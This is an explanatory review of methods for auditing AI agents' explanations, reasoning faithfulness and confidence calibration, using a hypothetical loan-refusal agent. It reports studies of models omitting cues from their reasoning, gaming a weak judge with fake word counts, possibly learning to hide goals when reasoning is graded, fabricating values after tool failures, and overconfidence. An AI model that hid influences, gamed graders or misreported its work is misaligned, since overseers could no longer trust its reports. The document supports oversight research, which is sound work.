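Models made all the predictions in these experiments. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (January 2026) had people make predictions as well. They collected answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 for yes/no questions that require some general knowledge, and produced follow-up questions in seven ways. Three sets of follow-ups came from language models. The other four were pragmatic perturbations, which change what a question assumes or implies. For example, "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?", and "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes a question about a sports car.

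The 28 human participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups on 50 questions. Their results were far less encouraging than those of the model judges:

| Predictor | Gain in accuracy from explanations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 31 points |
| GPT-4.1 | About 15 points |
| People | 2 points (61.4% to 63.4%) |

With about 700 human predictions in each condition, a gain of two points could easily be chance. But the participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This is worrying for anyone who plans to show such explanations to loan applicants, because the explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly more accurate.

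Much of the difference between people and models comes from the scoring. The model judges could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer, whereas people always had to choose. In one typical condition, explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36% to 66%, mostly because it guessed on 77% of questions instead of 44%. Its accuracy when it guessed rose only from 81% to 85%. Model judges were also poor substitutes for people, since they agreed with the participants' yes/no predictions only about 60% of the time.

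The participants' comments help explain the result. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question, but did harm when they contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to that question. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this as a sign of how the model would judge police officers.

In both studies, explanations helped the models making the predictions, and helped weak ones more than strong ones. Results in both also depended on the choice of follow-up question. People were right about 82% of the changed-quantifier questions before they saw any explanation, but only 36% of those that reversed an assumption. The sizes of the effects can't be compared directly, because Hong and Roth used much older models and a different task. The evidence that self-explanations help *people* predict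 a model's behaviour is weak.

### From single answers to agent runs

An auditor also wants to know which earlier instruction, document or tool output produced an agent's action. Finding that source is called trajectory attribution. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, the August 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, contains 1,351 runs. In 532 of them the agent did something unsafe, often because of an instruction hidden in the data it read. In 410 it refused an unsafe request, and in 409 it did its job. The loan refusal belongs in the last group because the agent was following the lender's instructions.

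Each run has one earlier entry labelled as the root cause, and some unsafe runs also have labels for the steps in between. A language model proposed the labels, software checked that each cause came before its effect, and another model reviewed the content. Chen and colleagues write that people verified the annotations, but the procedure they describe has no human step. They also accept that some runs have more than one plausible explanation. So the "ground truth" is largely a set of labels a model generated from the trace, and nobody tested them by changing the supposed cause.

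They scored two simple methods against these labels. In the incremental method, taken from Qian and colleagues, an entry's score is how much more likely it makes the final action. Leave-one-out removes one entry from the full run and measures how much less likely the action becomes. The table shows how often each method ranked the labelled cause first:

| Type of action | Position of the cause | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
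|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | Just before the action | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary task | Further back | 46.9% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe action | Just before the action | 41.3% | 85.2% |
| Unsafe action | Further back | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Safety refusal | Just before the action | 18.0% | 94.6% |
| Safety refusal | Further back | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| All runs | Any | 36.9% | 53.7% |

The two perfect scores mean little because those runs had hardly any other entries to choose from. When the cause was further back, both methods found it less than half the time.

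In the loan example, leave-one-out makes the tool's result appear not to matter. If an auditor removes that result, the next entry still contains 830/1,900 = 43.7%, so the refusal remains just as likely. The incremental method would identify the tool's result as a cause, but it could miss a cause that takes effect only in combination with a later entry.

Even a perfect score on this benchmark might not help the lender's auditor. In Chen and colleagues' example of an ordinary task, the root cause is the user's request. By that standard, the agent refused the loan because the lender asked for a decision under a 40% rule. This is true, but it doesn't explain why the agent refused the loan rather than approving it. The benchmark also treats a tool call and its result as a single entry, so it can't show whether the query or the database left out an employer.

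### Replaying the run

An auditor can get better evidence by changing an entry in the agent's log and letting the agent continue from there. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes software that replaces an action or a tool result, reruns everything after it many times, and compares the outcomes.

Redoing an early step also redoes every later one, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step where redoing it still changes the outcome. If a support agent reads a malicious message, decides to give a refund and then issues it, this rule should identify the decision, not the refund, as the step that mattered. So far he has validated the method only on small artificial examples with known causes.

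In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restored a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, substituted a different action and let the same agent finish the run five times. They added a control by repeating this with the agent's original action and subtracting its success rate, since an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt anyway. On 62 failures in a simulated online shop, the corrections proposed by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points.

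Their study also shows that labels can be a weak standard. Canale and Soulis cite Naagarajan and Streif, who found that always blaming the last step is correct 67–96% of the time on existing benchmarks of failed runs. That shortcut failed under replay, where a strong model did 17 points worse when it had to make its correction at the last step than when it could choose the step.

### Changing the income, then the postcode

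The lender can combine prediction and replay, much as Lumbroso proposes for testing reversal conditions. Replacing the tool's figure is better than deleting it, because a missing figure might lead the agent to ask for payslips instead.

In the loan-approval task of *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a language model writes two versions of an application that differ in only one respect. The lender could test the postcode the same way, changing only the postcode and whatever must change with it, such as the street name.

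Suppose that 20 reruns of each case gave these invented results:

| Income from the tool | Postcode | Share of income | Record predicts | Approvals out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,900 | Applicant's own | 43.7% | Refuse | 0 |
| €1,900 | Another | 43.7% | Refuse | 0 |
| €2,050 | Applicant's own | 40.5% | Refuse | 0 |
| €2,100 | Applicant's own | 39.5% | Approve | 11 |
| €2,100 | Another | 39.5% | Approve | 19 |

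Changing the postcode in the original application makes no difference because that loan breaks the 40% limit wherever the applicant lives. The first two rows therefore don't show that the agent ignores the postcode. The effect appears only at €2,100, where the limit no longer decides the outcome. A difference as large as 11 against 19 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

In this scenario the limit in the record is correct, and the record would get an excellent score on a test that varied only the income of people in the other postcode. But it omits the postcode, and its reversal condition would be wrong for this applicant in nearly half of the reruns. Changing one fact at a time from the original case would not have revealed this. The auditor had to change the income and the postcode together, which supports Mayne and colleagues' use of cases that differ in two respects.

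The lender should also lower the income stated in the application while keeping the tool's figure at €1,900 and changing nothing else. If the record is accurate, the decision should stay the same. As with the postcode, the auditor has to repeat the test with the tool's figure at €2,100 to see whether the stated income has any influence.

### How far prediction goes

An explanation can predict an agent's decisions well without describing how the agent makes them. Imagine an agent that refuses every applicant from a certain postcode, where nearly all applicants have low incomes. The explanation "refused because of low income" would predict most of its decisions there. It would fail only for the few applicants there with good incomes, so a test that included none of them would miss the error. A high score therefore supports an explanation only for the kinds of cases tested.

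The same limit applies to counterfactual explanations, such as "I would have approved this at €2,075". *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming changes that reversed their own decisions. But one prompting method, which guided the model with a rationale, made the proposed changes look more sensible to people and less likely to reverse the decision. It concludes that such statements are useful evidence of what a model relies on, but do not give direct access to its reasoning.

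Most simulatability tests also require a single answer, usually yes or no. An agent takes many steps before it reaches an outcome, so a reader might correctly predict a refusal but be wrong about all the steps leading up to it. The replay studies use long runs, averaging 66 steps in Canale and Soulis's set, but they test whether a model can repair a failure, not whether an explanation helps anyone predict the agent's behaviour.

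Replay also requires an environment that the tester can restore. The simulated shop was built for this, and Shah used mock tools. A live loan agent might email the applicant or run a credit check, and reruns must not repeat those actions. The lender can feed the agent stored tool results instead, but if the altered run asks for payslips that the original never requested, there will be no stored result to return. *CausalFlow* (2026) lets a model predict what would have happened when the software can't rerun the steps, but that prediction is another guess rather than an experimental result.

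For a six-entry run with one tool, these problems are manageable and testing is cheap. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1–2 for each complete investigation of a model's behaviour, which included 5–15 experiments. In one investigation, Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. After two misleading variable names were changed, it misread the code in only one attempt.

They also point out that anyone who can run the altered case doesn't need to predict its result. An auditor who wonders what the agent would do at €2,100 can try it. The explanation is still useful for deciding which changes to try first, and from the loan record an auditor would start with the income. The record gives no reason to try the postcode, so the lender needs its own list of facts that should never affect the decision and has to test those regardless of the explanation.

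## Testing whether written reasoning shows what drove a decision

The loan record gave the auditor no reason to test the postcode, but the agent's reasoning text might, if it mentioned the postcode. Many products show users this text, or a summary of it, as the explanation of an answer. A model writes the text before answering, so the text can influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But the model may have settled on its answer before it began to write, or may leave out something that affected the answer.

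### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a cue that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when the cue is included, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran early tests of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The cues included a user's remark suggesting an answer and a set of worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). They lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, yet only one of 426 explanations for answers that followed a cue mentioned the cue. For example, when asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible, Claude normally replied that shooting from outside the 18-yard box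 is part of soccer. When the cue favoured "implausible", Claude wrote that "eighteen" probably meant a yard line in American football.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, disclose more of the hints they use but still omit most of them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

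Anthropic later wrote in the reports it publishes with new models that the models hardly used the hints any more, so the test had stopped working. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 project at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputes this. The project tested six kinds of hint on 30 models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and all of them still followed some wrong hints. Recent Claude models followed them less often than the 2025 ones, while the GPT-5.6 models had some of the highest rates of following them and rarely mentioned the hint. The project couldn't reproduce the DeepSeek figures. The choice of judge may be part of the reason, since Claude 3 Opus found much less disclosure than Claude Opus 4.8 in the same transcripts. A rate such as 25% or 39% therefore depends on the judge as well as the model being tested.

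All 30 models were also less likely to disclose a hint when it was correct. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 without the questions that the model sometimes got right unaided. This is probably because a model can write a sound argument for a correct answer without mentioning the hint. This matters for the loan because the model can cite the 40% rule as a respectable reason for refusal, whatever else led it to refuse.

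A model that switches its answer because of a cue and doesn't mention it has given an incomplete account. But models also change their answers by chance. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found that these chance changes had caused an apparent decline in one of OpenAI's measurements. They now use some of the samples to decide whether a cue has an effect, and the rest to score the reasoning. Even if a model mentioned every cue that changed its answer, the test would cover only the cues that researchers thought to plant.

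### Loan applications and tool results

Ordinary facts can have the same effect as a planted hint. *Biases in the Blind Spot* tested Claude Sonnet 4 on loan applications and found that adding one sentence about religion changed some of its decisions. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, its reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

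Agents get much of their information from tools, and their reasoning seems to disclose the influence of this information less often than that of information in a user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions where a user's views might sway the answer, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. They put the same information about the user either in the user's message or in a tool's result. A judge model then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the information.

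If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and $V$ is the share of those whose reasoning records the decision, the rate of unrecorded tailoring is

$$U = F(1 - V)$$

For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 40% of those answers, $U$ is 30%. In every model, $U$ was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the information came from a tool. It was also usually higher when the model had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails.

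Gema and colleagues also told the models to attribute each piece of information to its source. This narrowed the gap in seven models, but in four of them this was mostly because unrecorded tailoring to the user's own messages increased. The €1,900 in the loan case also came from a tool, but Gema and colleagues tested preferences rather than financial facts and wrote the tool calls themselves.

### Editing the reasoning

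Edit tests check whether the text matters to the answer at all. Researchers change the reasoning, have the model answer from the changed version, and see whether the answer changes as well. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made four kinds of edit to the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions:

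| Edit | Possibility it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the text short | The model had already settled on its answer | Changed under 10% of answers on school science, over 60% on algebra |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The model ignores its own steps | Much the same pattern across subjects |
| Replace the text with dots | Extra computing time helps, whatever the text contains | No gain in accuracy |
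| Reword the text | The exact phrasing carries hidden information | Similar accuracy |

In one algebra problem, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four, so 7.2% of the population owned at least four. When the 24% in the model's written reasoning was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case, the answer clearly depended on the written reasoning.

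If the answer stays the same after every edit to the written steps, those steps probably didn't produce it, although, as Lanham and colleagues point out, they could still describe the process correctly. If the answer changes, the text influenced it, but something the text omits may have influenced it too. Suppose the loan agent approves the loan after the auditor changes 43.7% to 34.7% in the agent's reasoning. This shows that the ratio matters, but it doesn't rule out that the postcode also influenced the decision.

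The auditor would also need a control. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) includes a placebo edit, which changes the task's wording but not its meaning. If the answer changes after a placebo edit, the model may simply be unstable.

A more recent test is harder to interpret. In *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini planted errors in the reasoning of 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, on 30 problems. The models gave the answer that followed from the corrupted text in 56.1% of 1,320 trials. The newest large models did so in 67–69% of trials and the smallest in 35–42%. But Saffarini explicitly asked the models for both the answer the corrupted reasoning led to and a fresh one, so the newer models may just be better at following a bad argument to its conclusion. When asked whether a text contained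 an error, the models found it in only 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without, which is a reason not to use a model to check its own reasoning.

### What edits show about agents

An agent's written reasoning often affects what it does. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent had to keep track of which files were locked. In one experiment, the lock changed after the agent had read about it. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B usually relied on the outdated information, moving the file in 17 test pairs when it was locked and in 4 when it was unlocked. With its own written reasoning, the model moved the file in 4 pairs when it was locked and in 37 when it was unlocked. When the researchers supplied reasoning written for the opposite case, the agent's actions tended to follow that reasoning.

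Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied agents playing poker. Their actions contradicted their stated conclusions in only 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Extracting the conclusion from free text instead of a labelled field raised the measured rate to 22–26%, largely because of parsing errors. The agents' conclusions matched their reasoning less reliably than their actions matched their conclusions. When Haiku misapplied its own stated rule, it erred toward caution 99.5% of the time. A lender's auditor should therefore check whether a refusal follows from the stated rule, as well as whether the agent acted on its conclusion.

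Some of the text may also come after the choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small maze with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. When the text announced a decision, the preference had almost always settled already, a median of 523 tokens earlier. The preference had changed six times on average before settling, so the early reasoning did affect the choice, but much of the text after that point had no effect on it.

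### Comparing the text with the network's activations

Researchers with access to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can compare them with its stated reasons. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another computed the last digit. When researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. This is unusually direct evidence of an unfaithful explanation, but tracing a long agent run this way would be far harder.

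A common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact from the activations. In held-out cases, Okcu and colleagues' probes correctly classified whether the maze agent had the key 100% of the time before it reasoned and 89.5% afterwards. However, editing the activations gave the researchers little control over the agent's moves, whereas inserting reasoning from another decision redirected the agent. A probe can therefore find information that the model has but doesn't use. If a probe found the applicant's postcode in the loan agent's activations, that alone wouldn't show that the postcode affected the refusal.

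A better test changes the model's activations and measures the effect. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes activation replacements designed to produce a specific new answer. If the model gives that answer, the step probably mattered. A drop in accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because almost any damage could cause it. The study also runs an ordinary edit test on the same questions to measure how much the two methods disagree.

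Researchers can also set a model's internal state and ask the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a known concept and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. These successes suggest that a model's report can depend on its internal state. But at that rate, a loan agent's statement that it ignored the postcode is very weak evidence that it did.

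Internal evidence doesn't yet give auditors much practical help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors the output of several interpretability tools, and none of these predictors did better than one that read only the transcript. This was also true for models that wrote out their reasoning. A lender that rents its model from a provider usually can't see the activations.

### Does an omission matter?

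Turpin and colleagues concluded that plausible explanations of this kind could increase trust in a model without making it safer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava reply that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since no short text can contain everything a network computes. In some models, over half of the explanations that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to reason at greater length.

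Guan and colleagues think complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement. If a model skips "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication, any reader can supply the missing step. They care whether a monitor, usually another model, can detect a particular behaviour from the written reasoning. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning did far better than those that saw only actions and outputs, and longer reasoning was more informative.

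There is also good reason to expect written reasoning to reveal more on difficult tasks, because a model that can't solve a problem without writing down the steps has to include them in the text. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested this on 11 models with two kinds of hint. A simple hint gave the answer outright, while a complex one required a calculation. For example, if the letters are numbered from A = 0, the answer is the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and the answer is C.

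With simple hints, the models silently chose the hinted answer more often than they would have without a hint, by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the increase was at most 5 points. This supports the argument, but Dhoot notes that the models may have been unable or unwilling to work out the complex hints, in which case there was little influence to disclose.

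This gives the loan applicant little protection, because a current model can compare 830/1,900 with 40% without writing anything down. The number of tasks models can do this way is also growing. In Dhoot's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply multi-digit numbers without written steps, while most of the other models couldn't.

Gema and colleagues' results are also less encouraging than OpenAI's. When they asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect tailored answers, it ranked a tailored answer above an untailored one 71–73% of the time, where chance is 50%. Adding the reasoning text improved this by at most two percentage points when the preference was in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when it came from a tool. Reasoning text may be more useful for catching deliberate misbehaviour, which often takes planning, than for catching a slight bias.

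The two sides are partly discussing different uses of written reasoning. A company that scans millions of runs for sabotage benefits from any text that sometimes reveals a plan. The applicant has only one decision to go on, and reasoning that omits the postcode is poor evidence that the postcode played no part, so it can't replace the postcode reruns.

### Hidden reasoning and training pressure

Users often can't read a model's original reasoning. According to the Redwood project, recent Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it tested show only a summary. If a summary doesn't mention a hint, the model may have omitted it or the summariser may have removed it.

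Hiding the reasoning can remove most of the disclosures. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both the reasoning and the answer | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the final answers would find the hint in about a third of these cases, while someone with the full reasoning would find it in nearly nine out of ten. This is much better than the disclosure rates in Anthropic's 2025 study, but the figures are hard to compare because the hints and judges were different.

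*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models omit influences because mentioning them doesn't help with the task. Training could make this worse if a developer rewards reasoning that looks good, because a model could learn to stop mentioning the postcode while continuing to use it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warns that the usefulness of reasoning text may be fragile for such reasons. OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong training pressure directly on the text.

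Companies have accidentally graded models' written reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes how models that scored OpenAI's systems during training could see those systems' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI found no substantial effect on how well monitors could use the reasoning, and the reviewer thinks OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern raised by the mistake. But if a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one run out of a thousand and got a lower score only in those runs, it could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing OpenAI's overall measure.

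### Training models to report their own errors

Agents often give poor accounts of their own work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' reports mentioned only about one action in eleven.

OpenAI has tried training a model to follow its answer with a separate report, called a confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that the reward for this report depends only on its honesty, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer. The report lists what a good answer should have achieved, whether the model achieved it, and any uncertainties. GPT-5 had to write a confession in a quarter of its training, according to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

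In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and a weak judge scored both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to fool the judge by adding "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting bad answers during training, but the confessions became almost perfectly accurate. On other tests, training made the model more likely to report its bad behaviour as a failure, although results appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance.

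Confessions are less suited to the loan refusal. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* attributes most failed confessions to genuine confusion, such as a model not realising it had made a mistake. The loan agent may well have treated €1,900 as the whole income without noticing a problem, in which case it would have nothing to confess. Confessions may also be a poor way to detect hidden influences. Barak and colleagues found that, in many tests involving hints or biases, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning text.

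*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a reward for reasoning that affects the decision:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{decision correct}]\,(1 + 0.3\,d)$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the model's decision after its full reasoning differs from its decision after a shortened version, and 0 otherwise. This discourages reasoning that merely justifies a choice already made. It doesn't reward the model for mentioning every influence, so an agent could earn the full bonus and still leave out the postcode.

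For some errors, a clearer tool result helps more than training. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that in 10–25% of cases where a tool failed, agents invented a value or a reason for not giving one. Agents usually reported the failure honestly when the tool's response stated it, and adding one sentence to the instructions cut dishonest answers roughly tenfold. The income tool returned €1,900 with no sign that anything was missing. The lender could add a field showing how many of the applicant's named employers the tool found, here one out of two, and instruct the agent to report any it did not find.

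## Measuring whether an agent's confidence is calibrated

To check figures like the loan agent's 85%, the lender first has to define the event whose probability each figure estimates. It then has to compare many of these figures with how the decisions turned out.

### What the percentage refers to

The 85% could refer to a fact (the applicant's income is below €2,075), the next action (refusing now is better than calling another tool) or the whole task (the refusal is right, given what the applicant really earns). Syed and colleagues point out that even a well-calibrated probability is of little use to someone who can't tell which of these it refers to.

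A step and a whole task can have very different chances of success. If an agent takes ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore defines confidence as the chance that the current attempt will reach its goal, whether or not the current step is correct. The loan figures below use the same definition. A loan decision counts as right if it matches the result reviewers get when they apply the 40% rule to the income on the applicant's payslips.

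The auditor also has to decide which runs to include. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey found in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that counting only completed runs on WebShop, a simulated online shop, removed 47% of the usable sample. The excluded runs were about three times as long as the completed ones. A lender that checked only the decisions people complained about would also have an unrepresentative sample.

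### Four measures on 200 loan decisions

Suppose reviewers check 200 of the agent's decisions, both refusals and approvals:

| Reported confidence | Decisions | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 60 | 42 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| All (average 0.76) | 200 | 136 | 68% |

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and success. The auditor sorts the $n$ decisions into bins $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and weights it by the size of the bin:

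$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For the loans this gives 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.12.

The measured error depends on the choice of bins. If the auditor put all 200 decisions into one bin, the error would be only 0.08, because the overconfidence at 0.9 and the underconfidence at 0.5 partly cancel out. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) reports that one method's error on the same runs rose from 0.11 with five bins to 0.17 with twenty.

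The **Brier score** needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. A right decision made with 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The loan agent scores 0.238, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always reporting 0.5.

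**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Pairing each of the 136 right decisions with each of the 64 wrong ones gives 8,704 pairs. The right decision has the higher confidence in 3,052 of them, and the two are tied in 3,240. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 4,672/8,704, or about 0.54.

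The fourth measure scores the results of acting on the agent's confidence. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, give a right decision 1 point and a case handed to a person 0 points. They choose a threshold $t$, let the agent decide only when its confidence is at least $t$, and subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong decision. With this penalty, acting is worthwhile exactly when the true chance of success is above $t$. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) uses the same rule to derive the threshold from the penalty. If an error loses $\lambda$ points, the best threshold is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

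For example, at a threshold of 0.8, an error loses 4 points. The lender would let the agent decide the 100 cases at 0.9, gaining 70 points and losing 120, so it would have done better to give every case to a person.

The **Behavioral Alignment Score** (BAS) averages this result over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Each decision then scores

$$U(c, y) = \begin{cases} c & \text{if right} \\ c + \ln(1-c) & \text{if wrong} \end{cases}$$

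If the true chance of success is $p$, the expected score is $c + (1-p)\ln(1-c)$. This is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, so an agent can't raise its expected score by misreporting. Confident errors are penalized heavily, with a wrong decision scoring −1.4 at a confidence of 0.9 and −3.6 at 0.99.

The table compares the loan agent with one that reports 0.68 for every decision:

| | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | BAS |
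|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan agent | 0.12 | 0.238 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.68 | 0 | 0.218 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The constant figure scores best on three of the four measures, though it doesn't distinguish one case from another. A low calibration error is therefore poor evidence that confidence will help people decide which cases to check. King and colleagues found the same problem in a real method, which estimates success from the probabilities a second model gives to the words of the agent's last action. On software tasks its calibration error was only 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.47. Its estimates stayed close to their average of 0.69, which happened to be near the agents' success rate of 0.73.

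BAS can also distinguish between models with similar calibration errors. On a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral's medium-sized model had calibration errors of 0.68 and 0.69, but their BAS scores were −2.97 and −1.26. Wu and colleagues found that Llama had assigned near-certain confidence to more of its wrong answers. The standard version of BAS weights every threshold equally, which suits general comparisons between models. A lender that knows roughly what a wrong refusal costs should use its own threshold.

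### Which gaps could be chance

With 200 decisions, only one of the audit's gaps is clearly real. For decisions reported at 0.9, the 95% interval for the true success rate is roughly 61–79%, so the agent is clearly overconfident there. For those reported at 0.7, the interval is 58–82%, so the perfect match could be luck. For those reported at 0.5, it is 45–75%, and the gap could be chance. In about a quarter of audits, an agent that was right exactly half of the time would land at least as far from 20 successes out of 40 as this agent did.

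Chance gaps in either direction also inflate calibration error. Even a perfectly calibrated agent would average about 0.04 in an audit of this size, so 0.12 is bad but 0.04 would not be a concern. The AUROC of 0.54 is even weaker evidence, because if the agent's stated confidence were unrelated to its success, the AUROC would still be at least this far from 0.5 more than a third of the time.

Measured calibration also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose the 100 decisions at 0.9 consist of 60 applicants with one job, where the agent was right 54 times, and 40 with two jobs, where it was right 16 times. Its confidence matches its success rate for the first group (90%) but is far too high for the second (40%). Even if the agent doesn't change, its success rate at 0.9 should rise from 70% to 85% if only ten of the next 100 applicants have two jobs, and fall to 60% if 60 of them do.

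The tools an agent uses can also affect its calibration. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues found in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that tools that fetch evidence, such as web search, caused severe overconfidence, unlike tools that verify results, such as code interpreters. The lender's income tool fetches evidence, and an agent that gets a clear answer of €1,900 may not allow for the chance that it is incomplete. An audit should therefore report results by type of case and tool as well as overall.

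### Asking agents about their own chances

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success at several points. Before the run, it could read the code but not execute anything. During the run, it saw the work so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it saw the finished change to the code. In a second version of the test after the run, the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

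| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted three-quarters through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Predicted after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
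| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

The overconfidence is far too large to be chance. After the run, predictions exceeded success by 34 to 55 percentage points, while the uncertainty in a success rate measured on 100 tasks is less than ten points either way. Always reporting each model's average success rate would have given Brier scores of 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20. The best that the models' own estimates achieved was 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26. (That comparison is slightly unfair, since nobody knew the success rates in advance.)

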